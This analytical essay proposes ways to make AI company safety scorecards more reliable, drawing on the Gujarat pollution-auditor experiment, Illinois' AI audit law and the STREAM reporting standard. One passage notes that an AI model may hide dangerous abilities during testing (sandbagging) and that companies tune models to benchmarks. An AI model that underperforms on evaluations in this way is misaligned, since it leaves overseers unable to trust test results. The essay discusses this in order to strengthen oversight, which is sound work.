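In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution on three visits a year and reported to the regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But plants paid an average of about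 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half for new rules and randomly assigned an auditor to each of these. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

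Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at 75–100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

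Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones, which is encouraging for AI, where there are few auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The average also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, but the evidence that reports became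 more honest is stronger than the evidence that pollution fell.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a better-paid auditor could still take a bribe, and if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors could still win work through a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

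These results also suggest roughly how much to discount an audit when the company chose the auditor. Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, but only 56% were within it when the readings were repeated, so at most two thirds of the passing reports were right. By the same calculation, at most 92% of passing reports were right under the new rules. AI audits may be more or less reliable than factory audits, but a scorecard that gives the same credit whether or not the company chose the auditor probably gives too much credit to companies that did.

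### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and the audits start on January 1, 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

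The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the law, along with other material the auditor reasonably needs. The auditor's report must describe any material violations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the audit staff's conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

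| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| What pay can depend on | Often the findings, in practice | Accuracy, in the second year | Anything except the findings |
| Repeat checks | Little oversight | 20% of readings | None required |

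Illinois has banned companies from paying auditors more for a better report. But a developer can still drop a strict auditor the next year, and the law doesn't limit how long it can keep a lenient one. AI auditors will work for famous clients under close public scrutiny, so leniency may hurt them more than it hurt auditors in Gujarat. Relying on reputation alone would still be risky, since many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they could lose their right to work.

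The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law, including the requirement that a developer follow its own framework. A clean report will therefore be good evidence that a company did roughly what it promised, but it won't show that the promises were adequate or the model was safe. A scorecard could use the audit to raise the evidence factor for the practices it covers, without adding points for the audit itself.

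Lawmakers could bring Illinois closer to Gujarat's new rules fairly easily. The state will already charge large developers part of the cost of running the law, and it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes mandatory outside audits as a strong safeguard against conflicts of interest when the lab can't choose its auditor. Brundage and colleagues would accept auditors paid directly by their clients, but they suggest that publishing the terms of the audit may improve its quality. They also want limits on the other services auditors sell to those clients. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) likewise treats acting as both auditor and consultant as a serious conflict of interest.

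Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies, and Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all of them could leave too few. One compromise would be to let these experts advise on technical questions while people without shares make the findings.

Scorecard publishers could ask companies to pay into a common fund without waiting for a law. The publishers could then assign testers at random and have a second team repeat a fifth of the checks. Companies that refused would keep the lower evidence factor. An AI audit is harder to repeat than a water sample because it involves more judgement, but a second team could still rerun a benchmark, confirm which version of the model the testers had, and ask them how long they had access to it.

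### Reporting a test in enough detail to judge it

Independent checks are too expensive to run on every claim, so raters will still rely on company reports for much of their evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what these reports should contain. The standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) for chemical and biological capabilities, and was developed with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

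| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the test has and who graded the answers |
| Model elicitation (how testers drew out the model's abilities) | 3 | Which version they tested and which safeguards were on |
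| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain the results are |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Which people took the test for comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would prove the company's conclusion wrong |

A report gets 1, 0.5 or 0 for each criterion. One criterion covers which test scores would show a dangerous capability. A report gets half credit for stating whether the test could provide strong evidence for or against the capability. For full credit, it must also give the actual range of scores, explain why the company chose that range, and state whether it did so before running the test. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, a company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of human novices, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert laboratory skills.

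McCaslin and colleagues tried to make the standard hard to satisfy with superficial answers by asking specific questions, such as whether a report describes the question writers' experience in the field, rather than vague ones, such as whether it describes how a test was developed. A company can leave out dangerous or sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then adds a statement to the report.

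STREAM covers how tests are reported, not how good they are. A report can meet the standard even if its tests are "highly flawed", as long as readers have enough information to notice. In a scorecard, STREAM would therefore work best as a condition for counting a test as documented. Adding up the criteria a report meets would again reward disclosure over risk reduction. For a test with human graders and a human baseline, 23 of the 28 criteria apply. A report could fail to state which scores would indicate danger and what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, and still get 21 out of 23, or 91%. A scorecard publisher should make those two criteria compulsory.

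*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three company reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The companies wrote these reports before the standard existed, which makes the reports a useful baseline. If reports improve after companies have seen the criteria, raters can check whether the companies also improved their tests or only described the same tests better.

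STREAM also counts information only if it is in the report itself, which limits how much a company can gain from publishing in many places. A scorecard could go further and accept only, say, five pages per domain from each company. A company with forty research papers would then have to pick its best evidence. It would probably also leave out its worst results, so the limit should apply only to what companies submit, and raters should still be able to use court records, news reports and outside tests. A publisher could test whether a page limit helps smaller companies by scoring every company with and without it.

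### Two scores and a few minimums

In the 2026 Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute reports that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' conduct. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". That is a good reason to score disclosure and practice separately, as the Transition Pathway Initiative does with climate policies and emissions. A company then couldn't make up for missing tests by publishing a longer framework. The ESG research also supports separate scores, since ratings that combined promises and results mostly reflected the promises.

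Companies could still raise the practice score with documents if raters accepted their accounts of what they did, so the evidence factor should apply to that score. Journalists may average the two scores into one ranking. A publisher can discourage this by listing the practice score first and not calculating a total.

Minimums work best for a few items that nothing else can replace, such as a confirmed outside test or a named person with authority to stop a release. The Gujarat readings suggest how companies would game these minimums. When plants paid their own auditors, most particulate readings landed just under the limit, whatever the true level. A publisher should therefore have each minimum checked by someone the company didn't choose, and look harder if nearly every company only just passes.

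### Broken promises and reported incidents

If a rubric gives points for promises and never takes any away, a company has a reason to promise more than it intends to do. Deducting points for broken promises would help, but a very large deduction would make companies word their promises vaguely.

Suppose a scorecard gives 4 points for a firm promise and 1 for a vague one, and deducts points when outsiders notice a broken promise, which they do half the time. A company that never intends to keep its promise loses half the deduction on average, so it does better with a vague promise if the deduction is more than 6 points. A company that tries to keep its promise but fails one time in five loses only a tenth of the deduction on average, so it would still prefer the firm promise unless the deduction were above 30 points. A deduction between 6 and 30 points would therefore deter the first company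 without discouraging the second.

Within that range, the deduction should depend on how serious the breach is. In Gujarat, the plants that faced the harshest penalties cut their pollution most.

A company could avoid the deduction by weakening its promise just before breaking it. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Raters could keep every version of a framework and judge the company by the old wording for, say, 90 days after a change. A company with a good reason for the revision could publish that reason and ask for an exception.

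Incident reports need a similar calculation. If a company loses one point for an incident it reports and five for one that someone else reveals, reporting improves its expected score only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. For incidents that outsiders rarely discover, the gap between the two penalties would have to be much larger. A report should reduce the penalty for that incident without earning extra points, so that companies gain nothing by reporting trivial incidents.

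Illinois must set up a way for members of the public, as well as developers, to report serious incidents. This could make incidents more likely to be discovered, but it won't help raters much, because the state's freedom of information law won't cover the reports and the annual public summaries, due from 2029, will be anonymized.

### Testing the models directly

A scorecard's publisher can test the released model instead of relying on the company's description of it. For example, a team with ordinary paid accounts could spend 100 hours trying to get each company's model to help with a biological weapon, and record how often the team succeeds. A company couldn't change its result by publishing a longer safety framework.

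Companies can prepare for tests as well as for document reviews. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which companies tried many versions of a model to find one that did well on a particular benchmark. They also cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars. An AI model may also hide a dangerous ability during testing, which Stelling and colleagues call sandbagging. Publishers can make preparation harder by keeping the questions secret, writing new ones for each edition and repeating the tests after release.

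Tests through ordinary accounts measure a model with its safeguards on. They don't show what a thief could do with stolen model weights or what the company's staff can do with a more capable internal version. Tests without safeguards require the company's cooperation. Small differences between test results can also be due to chance. If testers make 100 attempts on each of two models and succeed twice with one and five times with the other, they have little evidence that the first is safer.

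### How to test a rubric

A publisher can first ask a second team to score the same evidence without seeing the first team's results or, where possible, the companies' names. Five people tried out a late draft of STREAM on two company reports, and McCaslin and colleagues used their feedback to clarify criteria. As with ESG ratings, agreement between the two teams wouldn't alone show that the scores are valid.

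The publisher could also run the experiment suggested earlier, in which raters score padded and weakened frameworks. Adding a version half as long, with every commitment intact, would show whether the rubric penalises concise writing. Each rater should see only one version of a given framework, so that raters can't spot the edits by comparing versions. If raters' scores for the same document typically vary by 10 percentage points, the publisher would need about 63 scores for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Scoring all 65 criteria that many times would be a lot of work, but testing only those most open to padding would make it manageable. The publisher could run a cheap first trial with an AI grader, although some earlier AI graders favoured longer answers.

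Anyone can test other weights in a spreadsheet. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, which puts Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI. If risk governance counted for less than about 19%, with the other three sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would lead. Microsoft would trail Anthropic under any weights, because Anthropic scores higher on all four dimensions. If scorecards published the range of ranks each company could get under different weights, readers would know which differences to ignore.

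The most demanding test is for raters to fix their scores in advance and see whether low-scoring companies have more trouble over the next year. Serious incidents are rare and depend on how many people use a model, so raters would do better to predict more frequent events, such as whether a company will publish its next safety report on time, keep a particular promise, or release a model whose safeguards outsiders bypass within a month. They should also make the same predictions from the length of each company's documents alone. If document length predicts these events as well as the scorecard does, the scorecard adds little information about conduct.

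### What stricter scoring would cost

Better evidence requires more access, which creates security risks. An auditor's laptop with details of a company's safeguards would be valuable to a thief. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on company premises. These restrictions protect secrets, but they also make mistakes harder to catch, because a second auditor can't check notes that the first wasn't allowed to keep. The company could instead store the records securely on its premises and let the second auditor examine them there.

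Audit costs would burden small companies most. If an audit cost $2 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 20%. Illinois exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its audits. A scorecard can't exempt a small company with a dangerous model, but it could scale audit fees with revenue and require audits only for models above a certain capability. Good reporting costs much less. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of STREAM's criteria.

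Companies may also refuse to take part. Most companies contacted for the latest transparency index didn't send a report, even though the index required no audit. Even companies that agree may push for easier checks later. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* warns that labs could gradually weaken audits to keep up in the race to build advanced AI.

Catastrophes are too rare to test a score against, however much access raters have. Suppose nine companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. They would have about a 40% chance of getting through a decade without one. If the risk were ten times lower, that chance would be about 91%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the companies were careful. Raters will learn more from bypassed safeguards, failed tests and incidents that nearly became serious,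 if someone independent is looking for them.
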